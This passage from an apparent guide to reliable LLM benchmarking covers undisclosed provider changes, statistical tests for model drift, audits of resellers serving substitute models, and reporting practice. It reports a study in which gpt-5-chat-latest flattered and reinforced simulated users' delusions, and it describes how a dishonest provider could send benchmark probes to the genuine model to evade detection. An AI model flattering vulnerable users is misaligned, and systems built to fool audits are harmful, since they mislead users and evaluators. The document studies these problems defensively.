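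Two more of the eight changes involved DeepSeek-V3-0324, on the hosts Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected requests for the same model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and the team suggests that these two hosts may have done something similar. Nobody has confirmed this, and the remaining five have no known cause.

### Anthropic's serving faults in 2025

Neither study monitored Claude, but Anthropic has published an account of unintended changes. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three faults in its serving systems. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

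The faults overlapped and affected several models. The developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's dates for two of them. One affected some Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and got worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also had problems for 56.5 hours, and Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) later added Claude Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

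The faults affected a small percentage of requests at first and 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives the same figure for the share of requests sent to the wrong servers.

Even at the peak, the effect on a benchmark score could have been hard to notice. Suppose a model normally scores 80%, and a fault affects 16% of its answers, making a fifth of the otherwise correct ones wrong. The score falls to 77.4%, a loss of about five questions on a test the size of GPQA Diamond. A team that ran the test once would probably attribute the drop to chance. If every affected answer became wrong, the score would fall to 67%, and most teams would investigate.

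These faults show that a model's score can change even if the provider keeps its promise not to change the weights. Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commentators saw this as a particular challenge. A fault can affect some requests while others sent at the same time under the same model name get normal answers. Averaging several runs would then hide the fault, but stray characters or an unusual number of broken programs in a log of individual answers might reveal it.

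In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic denied a common suspicion about why quality had dropped, saying it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot inspect its servers to check this, but they could run hourly tests over a long period to look for a daily pattern.

### Changes to Claude Code and to system prompts

A second round of complaints, in spring 2026, had a different cause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced them to three changes in Claude Code, its coding agent, which also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork. Anthropic said the API was not affected. The table gives Anthropic's dates, as quoted by gu-log (2026).

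| Change | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort went from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| A fault kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new system prompt instruction told Claude to be less wordy | 16 April | 20 April |

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of the second change. The company had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. This made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

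The three changes would not have affected a benchmark that sent single questions through the API, but any of them could have affected one that ran its agents through Claude Code, depending on its dates and settings. For example, a team that relied on the default effort would have tested high effort on 3 March and medium effort on 5 March, though neither the weights nor the model name changed. The third change lasted four days, but it lowered performance on one comparison by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, according to Claw Times. Teams that test agents therefore need to record the version of the agent software as well as the model.

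Anthropic says the caching fault got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and that it then took the company more than a week to find the cause. This was partly because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which most tests do not include. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that each change affected different users at different times, so their descriptions of the symptoms varied widely.

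Changes to a system prompt can also be unauthorised. In 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X received a modified system prompt in three incidents. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues report that xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update. These incidents affected a consumer product, so they are most relevant to studies of what users see, but they show that a model's behaviour can change within a day without retraining.

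### What user complaints can show

Although users were right in the two Anthropic cases, the 2023 debate about GPT-4 is a reason for caution when users say a model has got worse. Many suspected that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money, which OpenAI denied. Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence for this suspicion in the prime-number paper, and one of its authors confirmed that the paper did not suggest it. Another possible explanation for the complaints was that people notice more of a model's limitations the longer they use it.

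In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, who works on AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files that showed declining depth of reasoning, according to Claw Times. This is consistent with the lower default effort that Anthropic later disclosed. The tasks in those sessions also varied over time, so the analysis was not a controlled test, but it gave Anthropic and other users something specific to check.

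If a post claims a model has become 30% worse but gives no test set, dates or exact model name, readers should treat the number as unsupported, even if many other posts repeat it.

### Different hosts of the same open model

An open-weight model can also vary from one host to another. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) monitored Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on several hosts by regularly sending 800 short requests and comparing the answers with earlier ones. In November 2025, the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes, while DeepInfra's triggered an alert at nearly every check.

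DeepInfra plausibly served requests from a shifting mixture of machines or settings, and is unlikely to have replaced the model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that a change is hard to distinguish from constant instability at such an endpoint. In a benchmark, a change would cause a lasting shift in the answers, while constant instability would mostly add variation between runs. Both are good reasons to choose another host.

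Some changes have harmless causes. In December 2025, the monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. This is one of the few cases in which a host has confirmed a change that outsiders detected, and it shows that switching hardware alone can measurably change a model's answers.

The differences between hosts were consistent enough to identify a host from its answers. Over two days in late November, each host's answers were more similar to one another than to any other host's. The study did not measure answer quality, but Epoch AI's tests on GPQA Diamond had already shown that scores can differ between hosts. A paper that names "Kimi K2" but not the host therefore leaves out part of what it tested.

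### ChatGPT-5, two months apart

The monitoring studies detected changes in answers but did not run a benchmark before and after each change, so they do not show how many points a score would have moved. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. The best remaining evidence about scores comes from studies that repeated the same test after longer intervals.

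In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) measured how models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each. Graders counted negative behaviours (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) and positive ones (such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help), and weighted each by its strength.

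The team tested `gpt-5-chat-latest` in early October 2025 and compared the results with those of SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that had used the same 14 opening prompts in mid-August. The model showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August, but much more positive behaviour than negative in October.

The size of the October difference is less certain than its direction. GPT-5 was the grader in the comparison between the two months. Human graders also saw more positive than negative behaviour in the October conversations, but by a ratio of only about 2.6 to 1.

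The study did not repeat the test within either month, so it did not directly measure run-to-run variation. But that variation alone is unlikely to explain such a complete reversal across 14 conversations. In October, the human graders' average scores were 5.05 for positive behaviour and 1.95 for negative behaviour. The standard errors, 0.80 and 0.65 respectively, already include the variation between conversations.

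A more serious concern is that a different team ran the August conversations, and its setup may have differed. But `chatgpt-4o-latest` behaved about the same in both months, and a change in the simulated user or the grader should have affected its results too. A real change in `gpt-5-chat-latest` is therefore the most likely explanation, although this comparison can't rule out a setting that affected only that model.

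Kirgis and colleagues conclude that a model can change dramatically while its version stays the same, but their evidence does not show that the version stayed the same. The model name they used was an alias, which OpenAI documented as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT was using. OpenAI had therefore told customers that the model could change, even if they could not see when it did. The study is strong evidence against using an alias to test behaviour, but it provides no evidence about how stable a fixed snapshot is.

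### Eighteen months of materials predictions

*Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) tracked four GPT models for 18 months, using the same prompts and test questions throughout. Each model was asked to predict the bandgaps of various compounds, which determine how well the compounds conduct electricity. The table shows the average error, in electronvolts (eV), and the largest deviation from that average during the study.

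| Model | Average error | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT | 0.84 eV | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 1.3 eV | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 eV | 43% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 eV | 19% |

The 43% figure is the most striking and has the clearest explanation. The team attributes it to what it calls an undocumented change at the endpoint on 20 November 2024. That date also appears in the name of an OpenAI snapshot, `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, so the test most likely moved from one GPT-4o version to another, as in the prime-number study. Without the exact model name used at each point, readers cannot tell whether an alias began pointing to a new snapshot, the team switched snapshots or something else happened.

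The smaller deviations are harder to interpret. The team asked each question ten times and used the most common answer, which should have removed much of the random variation. If it also used its full test set of about 7,700 compounds each time, chance alone would probably not change the average error by 9%. But this measure gives extra weight to large errors, so a few very inaccurate predictions can change it a lot. The team also excluded any compound for which the model gave no usable number in ten attempts, so the scored set may have differed slightly between dates.

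The paper names both hidden updates and the models' randomness as possible causes, and its figures don't show which one is responsible. The largest deviation also tends to grow with the number of dates tested, even if the model stays the same. Running the whole test twice on the same day would have shown how much of a 9% or 19% deviation to expect from an unchanged model.

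## Testing whether a model has changed

Every test for a change compares two sets of answers to the same prompts at the same settings. A team usually collects the first set, the reference, when it first runs the benchmark, and collects the second set later. The test checks whether both sets could come from the same distribution, meaning that the model still gives each possible answer with the same probability.

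Some difference between the sets is normal because results vary from run to run. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the model is the same. A low p-value suggests a change, but the cause could be the model, the software or the hardware.

### Rerunning the benchmark

The obvious test is to run the benchmark again and compare the scores. This measures what the researcher cares about, but it misses small changes. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500), or 1.79 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 2.53 points.

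A measured fall of 5 points (1.96 × the standard error of 2.53) would be just significant at the 5% level. But if the true fall were 5 points, about half of all reruns would show a smaller fall, which would not be significant. The true fall has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7 points, to be detected 80% of the time.

Pairing the results by question makes the test more sensitive. If 10% of the 500 questions switch between right and wrong by chance, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 ÷ 500), or 1.41 points, and the rerun can reliably detect a fall of 4 points. Asking every question five times in both periods lowers the smallest fall it can reliably detect to 1.8 points. Each test then takes 2,500 calls, which would cost $1,050 at the earlier budget example's price of 42 cents per call.

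The team can measure the share of questions that switch by running the benchmark twice on the same day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* calls this a null test, because the true difference is zero. It also recommends that when a test finds no change, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed. If the paired rerun above measured a fall of 1 point, the 95% interval would run from a gain of 1.8 points to a fall of 3.8. The team could rule out a fall of 4 points, but could not conclude that the model was the same.

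A total score can also stay the same when the model has changed. This happens if, for example, a new version correctly answers 20 questions that the old one got wrong but misses 20 that the old one got right. A test that compares the two versions' answers to each question can detect this.

### Comparing sets of answers

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare the full text of the answers. In their main experiments, they gave the model the start of a Wikipedia paragraph and had it write up to 50 more tokens at temperature 1. They used 25 such prompts and collected an average of ten answers per prompt for each set.

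The test takes every pair of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If the API returns only text, it counts matching characters instead. The more matches, the more similar the pair. The test then calculates a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

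If the model has not changed, two answers from different sets are about as similar as two from the same set, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, and two from different sets match at 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6.

A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 6 is unusually large. It mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the MMD. After 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave an MMD of 6 or more.

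Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for example by adding a watermark or by quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. At the 5% significance level, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. When they instead replaced one model with another, the test caught every replacement except some between closely related Llama models, where it caught about three-quarters.

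Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results with the same method. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, often barely above the 5% expected by chance. The two results may differ partly because Gao and colleagues' median also covers watermarks. Even when the test finds no change, the model may have lost a little precision.

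### Tracking log probabilities

A much cheaper test is possible if the API returns log probabilities, because they show how likely each of the leading candidate tokens was, rather than only which token was sampled.

Log probability tracking, the method behind Chauvin and colleagues' hourly monitoring, collects several responses to the letter "x" in each period, ten in the team's experiments. Each response includes log probabilities for the most likely first tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them, and the test averages these for each token. If a token is missing from one response, the test uses the lowest value in that response. It then calculates:

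S = (1 ÷ n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens, aᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the reference, and bᵢ is its average in the new responses. A permutation test on the responses gives the p-value, as before.

Suppose two tokens have average log probabilities of −0.31 and −1.31 in the reference and −0.35 and −1.22 now. The absolute differences are 0.04 and 0.09, so their mean, S, is 0.065. This is strong evidence of a change if the averages normally move by about 0.01, but no evidence if they normally move by 0.1.

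In this example, the first token's probability fell from about 73% to 70%. A team would need roughly 4,000 answers in each set to detect that drop by counting how often the token appears. With log probabilities, ten answers per set can be enough.

### Watching for a tie to break

Border-input tracking, a method from a later paper by Chauvin and colleagues, does not require log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely first output token.

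A low temperature makes these prompts very sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose tokens A and B have equal logits, and a change to the model raises A's logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, A's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a team would need about 600,000 answers in each set to detect the change. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and a few answers are enough.

Exact ties should be extremely rare, but rounding can make two close logits equal or decide which of two nearly tied tokens comes first.

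To find border inputs, the method sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce at least two different first tokens. It then sends five of these prompts 50 times each to build a reference, and three times each at every later check. The team found at least one border input on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints.

The simplest rule would be to raise an alarm whenever one of the tied tokens fails to appear. With two evenly tied tokens and a reference that contains both, the chance of a false alarm from *n* new draws is:

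false alarm rate = 2 × (1 ÷ 2)ⁿ

When two tokens are equally likely, three draws miss one of them 25% of the time, and ten draws miss one 0.2% of the time. False alarms are more common with three tied tokens or an uneven split.

| New draws | Two tokens, 50% each | Three tokens, a third each | Two tokens, 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 78% | 73% |
| 5 | 6% | 38% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% | 35% |

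The team therefore combines several prompts. For each one, it adds up the differences between the old and new token frequencies and halves the total. If two tokens are equally likely, three identical draws give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. The test averages this distance over five prompts. An unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only if every prompt gives three identical draws, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Five prompts with ten draws each also worked better than one prompt with 50.

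The 0.1% figure assumes that the draws are independent. Requests that arrive together may share a server and a batch, so the same rounding could break several ties at once. This is a good reason to require a lasting shift, as the team did by counting only shifts of at least four days. But this rule excludes short faults, such as the 56.5-hour problem with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

### Accuracy and cost

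Chauvin and colleagues compared the methods on small open models that they had altered slightly by fine-tuning them, removing some of the weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher reading for an altered model than for an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The first paper used 290 altered versions of five models. Its costs are based on hourly sampling for a year, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens.

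| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The algebra test compares accuracy question by question, so gains on some questions cannot cancel out losses on others. Its margin of error overlaps with that of log probability tracking, so the table does not show which is more accurate. The difference in cost is much clearer, at a factor of more than 2,000. These costs appear to cover one new answer per prompt each hour, so a full set of ten answers per prompt would take ten hours to collect.

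The second paper used nine models and a range of changes, some even smaller. Border-input tracking had an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year. Model equality testing at temperature 0 reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The test sets differ, so the 0.90 for border inputs and the 0.915 for log probabilities can't be used to rank those two methods.

Both comparisons come from the team that invented the winning methods and designed the test sets. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and many of the changes were tiny. Border-input tracking detected even a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87, but a change that small would probably not affect any benchmark score. Model equality testing appears to work much better for detecting that a provider has swapped one model for another.

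### False alarms from repeated tests

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in one out of 20 checks of an unchanged model. If it runs every hour, it raises 24 × 0.05, or 1.2, false alarms a day and more than 400 a year. To expect only one a year, a team would need a level of 1 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.01%. A permutation test with 1,000 shuffles is too coarse for this, because it cannot distinguish a p-value of 0.01% from one of 0.05%.

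For their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues set a much stricter threshold than 5%. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses, a day's worth, with the 24 before them. This works well for sudden changes but could miss a gradual one, because each day would look much like the one before. Comparing new responses with the original reference from time to time can help catch gradual changes.

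Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence instead. Their monitor repeatedly compares an endpoint with a fixed reference and converts the p-values into e-values, which average at most 1 if nothing has changed. An e-value is like the payout from a $1 bet that the model has changed, at odds that give no profit on average if it hasn't. Someone who starts with $1 and keeps betting everything has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100 if the model stays the same. The team can therefore check as often as it likes and raise an alarm at $100. This simple version requires each bet to be fair given the earlier results. That may not hold when every check uses the same reference, because an unusual reference affects them all.

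The team tested the monitor by changing a model on its own server and checking every hour. The monitor detected a different model family, version, serving program or numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Each check requires 800 short requests, compared with 15 for border inputs, so this approach costs more to run.

A team that checks a model once before and once after a short benchmark run does not need such strict thresholds. Two tests at the 5% level have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and a cheap test is easy to repeat. False alarms become a serious problem in studies that monitor many endpoints or last for months.

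### What the tests can miss

The two cheapest methods do not work on many of the models researchers most want to test. One needs log probabilities, which most endpoints do not return. The other uses border inputs, which require a visible first token and a temperature near 0, a setting several recent models reject. Chauvin and colleagues could not look for border inputs on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints because the API hid the model's reasoning, including its first token.

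Turning reasoning off for the test can solve this where the provider allows it, but the result may not apply to a benchmark that uses reasoning. *A Calibrated Instrument* fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A test without reasoning could therefore detect a change that barely affects a benchmark that uses reasoning.

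Even at identical settings, a detected change may not affect the score. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.392) between differences in MMD and differences in accuracy on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Some pairs of models wrote very different code but had similar scores, often because both nearly always failed, in different ways. A single-token test gives even less information about the score.

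A provider that wants to hide a change can try to detect test requests. An account that sends "x" every hour is easy to recognise. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could send known benchmark questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider could tune a changed system until it gave the expected answers to known probes.

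A test can also miss a change if the provider, as part of ordinary engineering, stores answers and reuses them for repeated prompts. The test may then keep receiving answers from before the change. Fireworks disclosed in 2024 that it reused answers this way for similar prompts. Varying the wording makes reuse less likely, but the team must then collect a reference for each wording.

Providers can also unintentionally make a test more expensive. In September 2025, Chauvin and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models had started requiring at least 16 output tokens per request when accessed through OpenRouter. At the prices above, that would raise the cost of log probability tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still very little.

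### Checking for a substituted model

The same kind of comparison can show whether a host or reseller is serving the model it advertises. The reference then comes from the developer's API or, for an open-weight model, from a copy the researchers run themselves.

Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints for Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11 whose answers came from a different distribution than those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The answers from its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, though this does not show what Perplexity had changed. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI. Gao and colleagues released their code so that others could repeat the audit.

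Unofficial resellers are a greater risk. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. People use them because they are cheap or because the official API is unavailable in their country. The services' addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

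The team audited 24 endpoints from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. On MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through the resellers. Run-to-run variation could not plausibly explain this gap. The three services were among the most popular, so the failure rate may be different for the other 14. Nobody can now establish which model produced the results in papers that used these services, because a check today cannot show what a reseller served a year ago.

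Asking the model for its name is a poor check. Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave at most their family and developer, and were right less than 5% of the time when asked about their size or precision. A reseller can also instruct the model to claim another identity. Programs that recognise a model's writing style can tell different models apart, but in Cai and colleagues' tests on quantized copies, these programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

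Short, simple questions work better. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number from 1 to 100 or a favourite colour. Each model gives some answers more often than others, and this pattern differs between models, so the distribution of answers can identify a model. Bruckner set the threshold so that the test rejected genuine models and accepted impostors at the same rate, which was 7.3% with the full set of 40 questions and 10.6% with about 120 requests spread over eight questions.

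An error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a reseller after one test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 endpoints are fake. The test would catch about 46 of them, but it would also reject about 69 of the 950 genuine ones, so 60% of its alarms would be false. The error rate could be higher in practice, because Bruckner tested genuine cases by comparing two halves of a single data collection, while a real audit may compare answers from different weeks and servers.

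A newer test by Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, gives a p-value and works on several current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 reference answers per question from a trusted endpoint. For each question, it calculates:

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

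The expected counts assume that both endpoints choose each option at the same rate. Suppose the reference model chose "blue" 600 times and "red" 400 times, while the reseller's model chose "blue" 20 times and "red" 30 times. Then χ² is 7.9 and the p-value is 0.005. The test then combines the five p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest. If the other four were all 0.5, the combined p-value would be 0.025, low enough to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

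An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the paper's cost analysis, and the reference costs at most $0.96. For each of these models, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, averaged over one honest endpoint and 15 substitutes. This average is a weak measure of false alarms, because a test that detected every substitute but rejected the honest endpoint one time in 20 would still be right 99.7% of the time.

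Changed settings can also make the test reject a model that hasn't changed. When Miao and colleagues made small changes, such as adding a neutral system prompt, the test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time. When they told DeepSeek's model to answer directly or in a particular format, the test rejected the unchanged model almost every time. An undisclosed system prompt is also a problem for a benchmark, but adding one is different from selling a fake model.

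If the test rejects an endpoint, comparing its answers with stored results for other models and picking the best match can suggest which model the reseller is serving. In simulations with 16 models, ten answers per question were enough to identify the substitute 99.9% of the time. If the stored results don't include the substitute, the method returns the closest model instead.

A reseller might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests sent to the substitute, typically to within about 6 percentage points when that share is half. Smaller shares are harder to detect with some methods. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the answers from a quantized model and the rest from the original, model equality testing did no better than chance.

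For models with open weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with a genuine copy of the model on the researchers' own machine, using queries that are hard for a provider to recognise as a test. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often an endpoint chooses each available tool. If the endpoint used to choose web search 80% of the time and a calculator 20%, and the split is now 60% to 40%, the squared distance between the two splits is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08.

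### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to repeat the test with new answers, preferably at a different time of day. Two independent tests at the 5% level will both give false alarms only 0.25% of the time. These two tests aren't fully independent, however, because they share a reference. If the model has changed, the team can't collect a better reference, so it is worth collecting many reference answers at the start, when they cost little.

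The team should then look for a cause on its own side, such as an updated software library, a different default setting or a router that has switched hosts. Running the same test on an unrelated model helps. If the test flags both models on the same day, the team's own script is a likely cause.

The team can next check the provider's changelog. If it doesn't explain the alarm, the team can send the provider the model name, the dates and a few examples. Providers rarely confirm such changes, so the team should not wait for an answer before deciding what to do.

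To find out whether the change affects the benchmark, the team can repeat a random sample of the questions it has already run. Suppose the alarm comes after 2,000 of the 3,000 calls in the $1,260 example. Asking 200 different questions again would cost $84, compared with $840 for repeating all 2,000 calls. If 10% of the results normally switch between runs, the sample would reliably reveal a fall of about 6 points but could miss a smaller one.

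If the score has clearly changed, the team should not combine results from before and after the change, because the average would not be accurate for either version. It can rerun the whole benchmark on the new version or report the two periods separately. If the old version is no longer available, the team cannot finish the original run.

A change to a grader is easier to deal with, as long as the team has saved the answers. The team can check the new version against the human-graded sample, then use it to regrade all the answers. If the team confirms a mismatch with a reseller's model, the safest response is to discard the results and repeat the run through an official endpoint, since even answers collected before the team detected the mismatch may have come from another model.

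After confirming a change, the team needs a new reference for later tests. It can reuse a fixed set of prompts, but it usually has to search for border inputs again. Chauvin and colleagues found that the odds of a prompt being a border input on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was one on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if the other endpoint served a different model.

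## Designing and reporting a run that others can check

A benchmark team can design its run so that a provider's changes to a model, which the team can't prevent, have little effect on the comparison. It can also keep enough records for others to check the result after the model is no longer available.

### Fixing the plan in advance

Before the first scored request, the team should write down the exact model names, the settings, the number of repeats and the main comparison. It should also decide how to count refusals and unfinished answers, and what to do if a model changes or disappears during the run. Otherwise the team can pick the rule that gives the more interesting result, perhaps without meaning to. In the earlier example of a model that often reached its output limit, the score was either 72.5% or about 85%, depending on the rule for unfinished answers.

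Depositing a dated copy of the plan, known as preregistration, lets readers check that the team set its rules before the run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, recommends it in *Best Practice* (2026). The practice is still rare. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found no link to a preregistration for any result, although their sources may have had no place for one. If a provider releases a better model halfway through, the team can still include it and say that it was not in the plan.

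As in the pilot, the team should adjust its prompts on separate questions. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 2–5 questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On a small benchmark, this split leaves too few questions for a precise final score. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so about 50 would remain, and a score of 80% on 50 questions has a margin of error of 11 points. A team with a small benchmark would do better to tune on similar questions from another source.

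### Running the models side by side

All the compared models should run in the same period and in mixed order. The script shuffles the questions, then sends each one to every model before moving to the next. Suppose an update to the team's test machines lowers every score by 4 points halfway through the run. If model A had already finished and model B had not yet started, B would look 4 points worse than it is. In mixed order, each model loses about 2 points and the gap between them stays the same. If the run stops early, shuffling also makes the finished questions a random sample.

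If the team uses batch mode to cut costs, it should split the run into several batches and submit all the models' batches together. To save money through caching, the team should keep questions about the same long document together, but it can shuffle the documents.

Mixed order doesn't help if a fault affects only one provider. To detect such a fault, the team has to ask some of the same questions at different times. A team that plans three repeats can do this without extra queries by finishing each pass through the benchmark before starting the next, instead of asking each question three times in a row. If 10% of 1,000 questions switch between right and wrong by chance, comparing two passes would reliably reveal a drop of about 3 points.

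If the budget allows only one pass, the team can repeat a fixed set of 50 questions at the start, middle and end. This takes 100 extra calls per model, which costs $42 in the example at 42 cents a call. With only 50 questions, the team could reliably detect only a fall of at least 12 or 13 points. It should therefore also compare answer length, refusals and error rates, which may change visibly even when the score does not. The team can run the cheaper tests for change at the same time.

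### What to save

The script should log the same details as in the pilot, such as token counts and the reason each response ended. For every call, it should also save:

- the complete request, including the settings
- the raw response, before any software extracts the answer
- the time
- the model name that the API returned

The model name that the API returns can differ from the one requested, for example when the requested name is an alias that points to a snapshot. The script should stop if the returned name changes during a run. Even if the name stays the same, the provider could have changed the model without disclosing it.

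The International Network recommends keeping separate logs for the model under test and the grader, and recording the provider and the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact version of the evaluation software. A label on each log should show whether it comes from a trial, tuning or the final run, so that nobody later mixes a trial into the results.

Logs are small enough to save in full. The 24 million output tokens in the $1,260 example would take up roughly 100 megabytes as plain text, even if the API returned all of the model's reasoning. Publishing the logs is harder because they contain the questions, which may then end up in the training data of future models. A team that wants to keep its questions private can publish the result for each numbered question and give the full logs to researchers who ask. Logs with personal data need anonymising before anyone shares them.

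### Regrading when the grader changes

Saved answers are especially useful when a grader changes or is withdrawn. In this example, model A answers 70% of the questions correctly, model B 72% and model C 30%. The old grader passes every correct answer but also 20% of the wrong ones. The new, stricter grader passes 95% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Model | Truly correct | Score from old grader | Score from new grader |
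|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 76.0% | 68.0% |
| B | 72% | 77.6% | 69.8% |
| C | 30% | 44.0% | 32.0% |

B scores slightly higher than A with both graders. But if the team published A's score last year and tests B with the new grader, it will compare A's 76.0% with B's 69.8% and conclude that A is better by 6 points.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the old scores doesn't solve the problem. Model A loses 8 points under the new grader and model C loses 12, because C gives more wrong answers for the old grader to pass by mistake. The size of the drop could also depend on how each model writes.

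The team should therefore run the new grader on A's saved answers. At the prices used earlier, this costs $135 even with GPT-6 Astra, while producing the answers again would cost $1,260 and is possible only while A is available. If the team has lost A's answers and A has been retired, it can grade B's answers with the old grader, if that grader is still available. Otherwise, the team should report the two scores in separate tables.

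The International Network says grading should always be the same for all compared models, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to see what each model can do at its best.

### Overlapping runs before a retirement

In an overlapping run, the team tests the old model and its replacement on the same questions in the same week and reports the difference. OpenAI similarly advises its customers to compare answers, response times and costs on representative requests before they switch. For a benchmark that follows models over time, an overlapping run separates the effect of the new model from the effects of everything else that has changed.

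Suppose a model scores 74% on a 500-question benchmark in June. In December, shortly before it retires, it scores 71% and its replacement scores 78%. The December scores show a gain of 7 points, whereas comparing the replacement with the June score would suggest only 4. The old model's 3-point drop since June must have another cause, such as an undisclosed change or a fault in the team's own software. If the two models differ on 20% of the questions, the margin of error on the 7-point gain is about 4 points.

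These margins build up when a team links several models in a chain. After four replacements, each measured with a margin of 4 points, the margin on the total change is about 8 points. A team that wants to compare the first model with the fifth should use more questions in each overlapping run.

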